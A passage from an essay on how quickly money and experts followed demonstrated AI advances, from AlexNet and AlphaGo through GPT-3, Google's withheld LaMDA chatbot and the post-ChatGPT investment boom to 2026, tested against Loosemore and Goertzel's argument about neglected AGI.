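This makes AlexNet less of a turning point than it first appears. Google and Microsoft already had evidence from their own products that neural networks worked, and the contest showed that the same approach worked for pictures. The speech project also suggests a way around Goertzel's circular problem. The students showed a small result, a company lent them its data and computers for a few months, and they produced a bigger one. Nobody had to commit millions of dollars to an untested design, but this route is open only to methods that produce something useful at a small scale.

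A company with no use for the same technology could ignore it. In TeamDay's summary, Hinton recalls offering better speech recognition for free to Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone, which said it wasn't interested. Dean joked that its phone had a keyboard. This second-hand story resembles the early doubts about the telephone's value.

AlphaGo had a clear score and a much larger audience than AlexNet, but a better Go player had little practical use. Google already owned the program, so outsiders couldn't bid for it, and the governments that responded were paying for AI in general. This may be why South Korea's money was only loosely connected to AlphaGo's methods.

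### A sound method that could not yet win

AlexNet fits Loosemore and Goertzel's argument well if the history starts in October 2012, but much less well if it starts in 1989. Neural networks had some working demonstrations well before AlexNet, and by the late 1990s LeCun's networks were reading handwriting on bank cheques. Those successes did not bring the field much money or many people, so a lack of demonstrations can only partly explain the neglect.

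Large networks could not win a contest like ImageNet until there were graphics chips fast enough to train them and enough labelled pictures for them to learn from. Video-game players had paid for the development of the chips, and ImageNet's creators had paid online workers to label the pictures. So Krizhevsky could run the decisive experiment in his bedroom at his parents' house, as Hinton tells it, whereas Goertzel needed a large paid team before he could show anything dramatic.

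More money in the 1990s would probably have brought AlexNet's result forward by some years, but not by twenty. A generous funder could have paid for a big collection of labelled pictures and a share of a supercomputer, but the researchers would have had to know that they lacked these. Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once, and in the conversation with Hinton he called it a huge mistake that he had not made the networks bigger as he added processors. Hinton said he did not fully learn that bigger models work better until 2014. If TeamDay reports them correctly, two of the people best placed to advise a funder in 1990 would not have asked for the right things.

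Public contests also put methods that are not ready at a disadvantage, because they show only which method is best now. In 2010 or 2011, a funder who went by the ImageNet results would have put the money into the older approach of extracting visual features by hand-written rules, which had the best scores but was soon overtaken. A funder can't tell from scores alone whether a method is unsound or just needs better chips. Hinton advises young researchers to look for something they think everyone else is doing wrong, but most people who follow that advice will not succeed as he did, and a funder has no easy way to tell beforehand who will.

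An early AGI design could be stuck in the same position for years, because its inventors would have no winning score to attract bidders.

### The checklist for AlexNet and AlphaGo

| | AlexNet | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | October 2012, in the ImageNet contest | October 2015 in private, March 2016 in public |
| First money afterwards | $44 million, which Google bid for the inventors' company in December 2012 | 1 trillion won ($840 million) by 2020, which South Korea promised two days after the Seoul match; only about 260 billion won was new |
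| First large sum | The same $44 million; Google paid a reported $400–500 million for DeepMind in January 2014 | The same promise, though Google had already bought DeepMind |
| Did people who could pay see it? | Yes, the scores were public | Yes |
| Did they believe it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they know of a use? | Yes, in speech and image recognition | Not for the program itself; governments wanted an AI industry |
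| Could the owner expect to profit? | Yes, by improving existing products | Not from Go; governments hoped for growth and jobs |
| Could anyone afford the next stage? | Yes, several technology companies | Yes |
| Did law and owner permit it? | Yes | Yes |
| Length and cause of delay | About two months after the contest; more than 20 years before it, because of slow chips, too little data and widespread doubt | Two days for South Korea's promise; 16 months for China's national plan, which had other causes too |

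## GPT-3 and Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020–2022

GPT-3 and a chatbot that Google kept unreleased are the strongest recent evidence against Loosemore and Goertzel's belief that people now take up a demonstrated advance at once. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. It could do far more kinds of task than AlexNet, whose inventors auctioned their company two months after winning a contest, yet no rival published a comparable model that year. Google's chatbot could talk about almost any subject, but the company kept it from the public for about three years.

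### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 was a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on a huge collection of writing from the internet. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

A user could describe a task to GPT-3 in ordinary words or give it a few examples, and it would often do the task without further training. For instance, a user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, and GPT-3 would supply the French. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) lists arithmetic, translation, anagrams and the analogy questions from American college entrance tests among the tasks it could do this way.

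OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for any of these tasks. Branwen's explanation is that a network can memorise some of the sums it sees, but not all the arithmetic on the internet. With enough varied text, a general method of adding becomes the easiest way to predict the next number. Learning to predict varied text could also produce a general ability to pick up new tasks from examples.

GPT-3's results were unreliable. The AI critics Marcus and Davis (2020) gave it a story about a lawyer who needed something to wear to court, and it had him wear a bathing suit. When they asked where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, it replied that the person had a lot of clothes.

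GPT-3 was cheap for a large company to train. Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* cites an estimate of $12 million for the computing, while Branwen put it nearer $5 million. He also noted that GPT-3 took only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program made by Google's DeepMind. Google had therefore already paid for a project that used about half as much computing as GPT-3.

### A cool reception, then a warm one

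OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the paper disappointing and the program "just a bigger GPT-2". He complained that it did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, which was a fair reading of the scores. Branwen was far more impressed. He thought the usual tests largely missed what was new about GPT-3, and he urged people to read what it wrote instead.

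Opinion changed once people could try GPT-3 themselves. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to it over the internet, and by 29 July Chen and Chokshi (2020) were discussing "all the buzz" in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In September, Emerald's *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism* (2020) reported considerable excitement about business uses, along with worries about bias and misuse. The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award before the end of the year.

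A working invention can evidently fail as a demonstration if its owner presents it badly. GPT-3's test scores made it look less impressive than it was, whereas AlexNet's score had made its superiority obvious. But the resulting delay was only about two months, and Loosemore and Goertzel could reasonably reply that a paper full of test results is not what they meant by a practical demonstration.

### Jones's argument that AI was in an overhang

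In late July 2020 the London machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that companies could already build systems far more powerful than GPT-3 but had not realised it. He expected GPT-3 to prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger, with "timelines measured in months".

He first considered what the big technology companies could afford. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, very roughly $100 billion a year in total. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labour, and a company could build a model a hundred times larger for about $1 billion. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, which he thought would take much longer to reach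 the market.

He then looked for other limits. Training GPT-3 for a year would have occupied about $5 million worth of chips, around 1% of what the chipmaker Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. Several projects a hundred times larger could use up the whole supply, and manufacturers would struggle to increase it within months. Engineers might also find it hard to connect so many chips. A model a thousand times larger would need about ten trillion word fragments of text, but he thought enough writing existed to provide them.

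Jones also considered whether the owner could make a profit. A company could not patent a trained model the way it could patent a drug, so if many companies built one, competition might reduce their profits to almost nothing. He doubted this would matter much while there was so much human work for the models to replace.

That answer depended on Jones's claim that GPT-3 had obvious and immediate economic value, which was the weakest part of his argument. Checking for mistakes like the bathing suit could have cost more than the program saved. Executives who had seen such mistakes could have noticed GPT-3 and still doubted its value. Jones's point about affordability was stronger, since even a complete failure would have cost any of these companies only a small part of its annual budget.

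The hundredfold projects did not appear in the following months. Nine months later, Jones called his own post "shrill" and thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely in the near future, though a tenfold one remained possible. He still believed there was an overhang, but wrote that persuading the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

### The scaling hypothesis as a dispute about investment

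Branwen thought they were hard to persuade because most researchers did not accept the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models trained with more data and computing power keep gaining general abilities. Many thought it absurd, though OpenAI's leading researchers accepted it.

OpenAI had some evidence for it in the form of a "scaling law". Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text by a number called its loss, and lower is better. The law that OpenAI's researchers fitted to the GPT-3 models was:

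loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing used in training, measured in units of a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computing would give about 1.24, or 28% lower. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by roughly a tenth.

An investor who trusted the formula could therefore calculate how much a bigger budget would lower the loss, but not what the resulting model would be able to do. Branwen wrote that he didn't know which abilities would come with a lower loss, and knew of nobody who did. He expected them to be valuable, because a model that already has good grammar and common facts can improve its predictions mostly by following arguments, keeping track of people and understanding cause and effect. An investor who accepted the formula but doubted this would see a large bill for a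 small improvement in guessing words, and might decide not to pay.

In his account, Google's two AI laboratories had different reasons for holding back. Google Brain preferred work it could soon put into a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind aimed at AGI, but believed researchers would have to find the right algorithms for each part of intelligence in turn. It was willing to scale up a method that had already worked, as it had with Go, but its funding from Google was secure and it saw no need to put all its resources into one idea.

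OpenAI had no such patron. It had changed from a pure non-profit into a non-profit that owned a company, to take investors' money. Branwen pointed out that it had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. On 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, he wrote that no other organisation's model had come near GPT-3. He argued that rivals had the chips, money and staff, but not "the courage of their convictions".

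He was an outsider guessing at motives, partly from what researchers posted on Twitter. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said much the same about his own company in a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures*. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 used, in 2017. Brin said that Google "for sure messed up" by not taking it seriously enough and not investing in the computing to scale it up. He was speaking with hindsight about a failure to scale up one technology, at a company that had been building its own AI chips and large data centres for years.

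Some of the doubt was reasonable. Even Branwen, who was sympathetic, had expected the gains to shrink before models reached 100 billion parameters, so there were grounds for caution until May 2020. Brin also said that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing over the previous decade, so DeepMind's search for them looks less like a mistake. The doubters are harder to defend after GPT-3 continued the trend, because they could so easily have afforded another test.

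### Neglect or an ordinary lag?

OpenAI continued to attract funding after GPT-3. Microsoft, already an investor, licensed GPT-3 in September 2020, four months after the paper, and invested again in 2021. That year, several former OpenAI employees founded a rival, Anthropic, and raised $124 million, about ten times GPT-3's estimated computing cost.

Competitors followed more slowly. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and DeepMind published Gopher, with 280 billion, in December. Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022. In May 2022 Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and that Facebook was giving one away. He added that researchers who had once called scaling absurd now found it obvious and boring.

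Outsiders also learned of these projects late. DeepMind had apparently started on Gopher long before it published the results, so at least one rival seems to have reacted sooner than outsiders could tell. A company could evidently train a model the size of GPT-3 without outsiders noticing, though rumours might give away a secret project on the scale of the atomic bomb, as Levin and Maas assumed.

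This lag of one to two years was too short to count as neglect. Any company that decided to copy GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 still had to assemble a team, obtain chips, collect text and train the model. The telephone progressed no faster in its first year and a half. But the new models were only a few times larger than GPT-3, far short of the hundredfold increase that Jones had shown the companies could afford, so the overhang remained.

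The transformer was hardly neglected after it appeared in 2017. Google soon used it in products, and OpenAI built the whole GPT series on it. The idea that a much larger transformer would be much more capable went unfunded for longest, and until GPT-3 nobody had demonstrated it on such a scale. A stricter critic could still measure the lag from 2017, and Brin's admission supports this. The lag would then be about four years for Google.

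Branwen's own forecasts show how hard it was to predict the response. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 unlikely to start an arms race. In a note from 2025 he says that the race he had asked about did, roughly, happen. His 2022 essay contains more predictions, with later comments on how they turned out:

| Forecast in May 2022 | What happened, by his own later account |
|---|---|
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly | Wrong, and his most important error: ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot of November 2022, panicked them into doing so |
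| Somebody would get round to generating music | Right: two start-ups did it, and were sued |
| Neural networks would take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely right |
| The largest image models would stop falling for deliberately misleading pictures | Unproven, because researchers moved on to other work |
| DeepMind might build a much larger version of Gato, its program for many different tasks | Unknown, because Google moved the researchers to a rival for ChatGPT |

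He predicted the technology better than the behaviour of companies. He does not blame himself for failing to predict ChatGPT, because he thinks nobody can predict a Sputnik moment and ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. His forecast about publicity also described Google well when he made it.

### Meena and LaMDA

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, he and his colleagues worked on it privately for years under the name Meena. Google researchers published a paper on it in early 2020, months before GPT-3. They had trained it on 40 billion words of social media conversation and described it as a chatbot "that can chat about anything" (quoted in 9to5Google,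 2023).

The team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, they thought Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

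Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined De Freitas. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. The two men told colleagues that such programs would change how people searched the internet. They asked Google to let outside researchers use LaMDA and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they also asked Google to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but the public still could not try it.

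At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai presented two recorded conversations, one with LaMDA answering as Pluto and the other with it answering as a paper aeroplane. The presentation still drew criticism. Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who had co-written a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA, had left a few months earlier. She said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper, which Google denied. The AI Now Institute quotes its co-founder Meredith Whittaker as saying that Google must already have been planning the LaMDA announcement when it tried to stifle Gebru's research.

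When Shazeer and De Freitas prepared to leave Google, Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which opened its own chatbots to the public the next year. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, says the company decided not to after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy.

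In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas in a deal reportedly worth about $2.7 billion, which also covered a licence to Character's technology and bought out its investors. Even so, Google paid a remarkable sum to recover two researchers who had mainly wanted permission to release their work when they were there.

### Why Google waited

Google's official explanation was that a research prototype is very different from a product people can safely use every day, and that it had to be more careful than a small start-up. This was partly right. Tools built on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, it soon had to limit the length of conversations because some became disturbing.

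But current and former employees told the Journal that executives were also worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question in one paragraph gives users less reason to click on links, including paid ones. It could also take visitors away from news sites and other publishers, with whom Google was already in dispute. Brin said Google had been "too scared" to release its chatbots because they "say dumb things".

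Google's standards for releasing AI products were adjustable. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, suggested compromises to speed up releases. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, instead of 99%. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the LaMDA work, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. The safety concerns may well have been sincere, but Google was weighing them against the disadvantages of waiting, which ChatGPT had increased.

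It could make sense for a start-up to release a chatbot that a large company would withhold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot would earn its owner $8 billion but carry a 5% chance of a scandal that destroys a tenth of the owner's value. A start-up worth $1 billion would lose an average of only $5 million from scandal, so it should release the chatbot. A company worth $1 trillion would lose an average of $5 billion. If the chatbot also took $4 billion of profit from the company's search business, releasing it would lose the company $1 billion overall.

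Once the start-up has released its own chatbot, the large company will lose that $4 billion whatever it does. Releasing its chatbot would now gain it $3 billion, or $1 billion if competition cut the chatbot's earnings by a quarter. The technology and the risk of scandal have not changed. This example greatly simplifies Google's position, but it explains why a company might hold back an invention for years and then rush to release it within months.

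LaMDA had both money and experts, so in that sense it was not neglected. Google kept funding it, and Pichai's effort to keep its inventors suggests that he saw at least some of its value. Unlike Edison, who left the phonograph alone for years, Google kept improving LaMDA, though it did not release it. The delay did not stop other companies, because Google had published the transformer for anyone to use and the two inventors could take their experience elsewhere. Loosemore and Goertzel expected something similar when they doubted that a team could keep an AGI secret.

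An AGI's owner might have similar reasons to keep it from customers, and a scandal involving a more capable system could be much worse. But while a chatbot earns little until the public can use it, the kind of AGI Loosemore and Goertzel describe could do research inside the laboratory that built it. The owner could therefore profit without releasing it, and would have strong reason to keep funding it.

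### The checklist for GPT-3 and LaMDA

| | GPT-3 | Meena and LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | May 2020 in a paper, and that summer to selected users | Early 2020 in a paper, and May 2021 in recorded conversations |
| First money afterwards | Microsoft's licence in September 2020 | Google's continued internal funding |
| First large sum | $124 million for Anthropic in 2021, for rival research; Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 | A reported $2.7 billion in 2024, in the deal that brought the inventors back |
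| Did people who could pay see it? | Yes, though the paper hid its strengths | Google's executives did; outsiders saw only selected examples |
| Did they believe it? | They believed that it worked, but many doubted that larger models would be much better | Yes, but they doubted that it was safe and accurate enough |
| Did they know of a use? | Several, all limited by its mistakes | Yes, in search and Google Assistant |
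| Could the owner expect to profit? | Uncertain, because rivals could build their own | Uncertain, because it threatened search advertising |
| Could anyone afford the next stage? | Yes, easily | Yes |
| Did law and owner permit it? | Yes | The law did; Google allowed development but not public release |
| Length and cause of delay | One to two years before rivals published comparable models: doubt about scaling, and the time needed to build them | About three years before public release: fear for Google's reputation and search business, and real faults in the chatbot |

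## ChatGPT and the spending that followed, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and less than two months later Microsoft promised the company billions of dollars. ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and answered questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million were using it by January. Its abilities were less new than the size of its audience. OpenAI had built it on one of its GPT-3.5 models, and programmers had been able to pay to use similar models for months.

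### The first year

Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. It gave no exact figure, but press reports put the sum at $10 billion, ten times what Microsoft had committed in 2019. ChatGPT may have sped up the deal, but it probably did not start the negotiations, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were discussing further investment.

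Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and soon announced Bard. Google and Amazon also bought stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI's younger rival. Amazon promised it up to $4 billion in September 2023, and Google up to $2 billion a month later, a combined maximum of almost 150 times Anthropic's revenue that year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, an article on the document Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, gives that year's revenue as $41 million.

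Spending on data centres and chips took longer to rise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent about $127 billion on capital expenditure in 2023, no more than in 2022, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024). Microsoft, which had seen OpenAI's work from the inside, increased its spending by 45%. Amazon cut its spending, and its finance chief expected slightly more than $50 billion for the year, down from $59 billion, with less going to warehouses and transport (S&P Global, 2023). Meta also cut its spending while shifting its plans towards AI.

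The total therefore did not grow in the first year after the most popular AI demonstration so far. Much of this was probably because Amazon was still undoing its pandemic expansion and large data centres take a long time to plan and build, rather than because companies hesitated. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* notes that even Google, with its long experience of building data centres, needed more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up noticeably. Google's capital expenditure then rose by 63% in 2024.

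### The figures by year

The capital expenditure figures in the table below are for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and the 2025 total comes from the retrospective. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), by the blog's author Charles Fitzgerald, adds up what the companies had spent by September and what they expected to spend in the full year. The 2022 figure is from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which does not name its companies but gives similar totals for the later years.

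Private AI investment is harder to determine. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives $33.9 billion for 2024, up 18.7% from 2023 and more than 8.5 times the 2022 level. It presents this as the total for all AI, which contradicts the $150 billion it gives for the same year. The smaller figure almost certainly covers only generative AI, which produces text, pictures and similar material. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) mentions a projection of nearly $200 billion for 2025 but gives no source.

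Many of the revenue figures are run rates, which project a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period. A fast-growing company's run rate is therefore higher than its actual revenue over the past year. OpenAI's figures come from its finance chief, and *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports the one for 2025. Anthropic's figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Most of the valuations before 2026 come from newspaper reports published when the companies sold shares.

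| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Private AI investment | OpenAI: revenue; valuation | Anthropic: revenue; valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | Under $4 billion, generative AI only | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | $155 billion | About $29 billion, generative AI only | $2 billion run rate‡; $29 billion† | $41 million; about $4 billion† |
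| 2024 | $251 billion | $150 billion, including $33.9 billion for generative AI | $6 billion run rate‡; $157 billion | $1 billion run rate in December‡; about $18 billion† |
| 2025 | $416 billion | Nearly $200 billion, projected | Over $20 billion run rate‡; $500 billion† | $9 billion run rate at the end of the year‡; $183 billion |
| 2026 | Over $515 billion by September; $720–740 billion expected | $187 billion in two funding rounds alone | About $10 billion in the third quarter†; $852 billion in March, $1.25 trillion in November† | $33.2 billion by September‡; $965 billion in May, $1.1–1.5 trillion in November |

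† Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources. ‡ A company's own figure or interim accounts, which auditors may not have checked.

The two funding rounds of 2026 were OpenAI's $122 billion in March and Anthropic's $65 billion in May. OpenAI's latest figures are the least certain. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* repeats them from CNBC, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the new round. In September Axios had reported, also from unnamed sources, annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is a rate of only $40 billion a year, so at least one of the reports is probably wrong or uses an unusual definition.

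Leaks about Anthropic were more accurate. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, and the prospectus later showed about $11.6 billion. In November Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in its IPO, the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including the shares it had set aside for employees and others. The shares closed 17% above that price on the first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

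### Two older yardsticks

The four companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. That is nine times the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas derived from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and seven times the $100 billion a year that the AGI-09 survey asked about. Adjusted for the growth of the American economy since 2020, the $80 billion would now be closer to $125 billion, and the companies expect to spend about six times that.

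The comparison with Apollo is much looser than it looks, because the big technology companies already spent $97 billion in 2020, by Vanguard's count, when nobody was running an AGI project on Apollo's scale. They were building warehouses and the data centres behind online shops, search engines and office software.

The companies still spend a lot on their older businesses. Almost $40 billion of Amazon's spending in 2025 went on its retail business, and Google's data centres also run Search and YouTube. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that company statements broadly support the view that AI is driving the growth in spending, but notes that the companies do not disclose AI's exact share. A large part of the AI spending also goes on capacity to answer customers' requests rather than on research.

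The totals also leave out some AI spending. Meta owns 20% of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana through a separate entity, and will record its payments for using the site as running costs. SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

The companies would need to spend about 11% of their $730 billion in capital expenditure on developing more general and capable systems to reach the $80 billion yardstick, and about 14% to reach the $100 billion one. Outsiders cannot check whether they spend that much.

 

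Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the scale. In the year from September 2026, it must pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. One laboratory's commitments are therefore already close to the older yardstick, though this figure too covers serving customers as well as training new models.

### What investors were responding to

ChatGPT's abilities alone can't explain the timing of the spending. In the summer of 2022, any large technology company could have tried OpenAI's earlier models, which were only somewhat worse. The main new fact by January 2023 was that tens of millions of people wanted to use such a program. Executives who had doubted a chatbot's value could now rely on that demand instead of their own judgment.

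Revenue was too small to explain the early investments (Anthropic's was $41 million), but it explains the later ones much better. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise* cites the wide use of its programming tool, Claude Code. This revenue depended on the models' abilities, because businesses were paying for work that the models of 2022 could not do.

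The companies that build data centres also point to customers. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon's or Google's executives when they presented their results in October 2026. They talked about demand for cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet. Executives have good reason to stress sales to shareholders whatever their private hopes are, but Microsoft's cloud revenue did grow by 48% in a year, and Google's more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

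Fear of rivals is harder to measure, but Google's behaviour suggests that it contributes to the spending. Google's AI answers have made its search engine less profitable, which is the risk that had made it cautious about LaMDA. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, but kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. As with its rushed chatbot, Google may prefer a poor return to leaving the business to a rival.

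On this evidence, users and fear of rivals probably mattered most in 2023, and revenue has mattered more each year since. Promises of AGI seem to have mattered most to investors in companies that had little or nothing to sell.

### The case that it is hype or a bubble

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by the technology researcher Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, gives the promises a much larger role. Ordinary hype ends when the product disappoints, as it would if a company promised a better insulin and plainly failed to deliver it. In what the paper calls "deep hype", the promised transformation is so distant and so vaguely defined that nobody can check it now. A company that promises AGI can therefore change its products, its dates or its definition and keep raising money, while investors who fear missing out have to decide quickly.

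Shukla adds a technical reason for doubt. He plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against the computing used to train them. On his fitted curve, the largest models gain only one or two percentage points from each tenfold increase in computing. But scores on any test must level off as they approach 100%, and the leading models of 2025 were close to 90%, the score Shukla uses as a stand-in for AGI. This suggests that the test had little room left to show improvement, not that the models had stopped improving.

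The financial argument is stronger. In the first nine months of 2026 the four big companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, not counting leases, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. (Its net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is less alarming than it sounds, because most of it is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.)

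Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale, and Anthropic buys computing from several of them. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. If the race slowed, part of this demand would disappear.

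According to S&P Global (2026), companies in such investment cycles usually keep spending until the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, and then cut back. Analysts expect five companies to account for 52% of capital expenditure in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 2028, up from 13% in 2020. With spending this concentrated, a mistake by a few boards could do a lot of damage.

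Against this, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats capital investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That is a reasonable starting point but weak evidence against a bubble, since investors in internet companies had their own money at stake too, and lost it in 2000. Anthropic's sales are better evidence, because more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Shares could still be far too expensive, as they were in 2000 even though the internet worked.

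Investors had become more careful by the autumn. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then cut its target to $15–20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

A bubble would make neglect less likely while it lasted, because investors who fund almost everything will fund some sound projects too. After a crash, funders might distrust even impressive demonstrations, and the inventors of an AGI that appeared then might need longer to convince them. Computing would at least be cheap, because the data centres built during the bubble would still be there.

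### Paying researchers who had no product

Some investors have funded laboratories that had no product. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors and later OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion by September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2025 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, 80 times the five-year budget that Goertzel could not raise. The lab released its first product, a tool for adapting existing AI models, about three months later.

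These investors had seen demonstrations, but the founders had made them for earlier employers. Sutskever had helped to create AlexNet and the GPT models, and Murati had led the teams behind ChatGPT, while Goertzel had nothing comparable to show.

A laboratory that raises money on its founders' reputations can lose those founders to a richer rival. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta soon afterwards. Loosemore and Goertzel expected experts as well as money to gather around a working AGI. Experts have already gathered, mostly at rich companies or those founded by famous researchers.

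### How a cheap outsider would fare now

If AGI comes from very expensive training, its makers will have billions of dollars before it exists, so the old question about neglect hardly arises. An early AGI could lack funding only if someone built it cheaply, probably using a method the large laboratories had dismissed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, is a partial test of whether visible abilities attract funding quickly. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost only about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Within a week of the release, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a single day because investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. DeepSeek was not overlooked, and by October 2026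 it was close to raising $12 billion. The test is only partial because DeepSeek used much the same kind of network as its rivals, so experts knew how to judge it.

Yann LeCun's new company shows that an unfashionable approach can attract funding, at least when its founder has won the Turing Award. LeCun thinks that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion within a few months.

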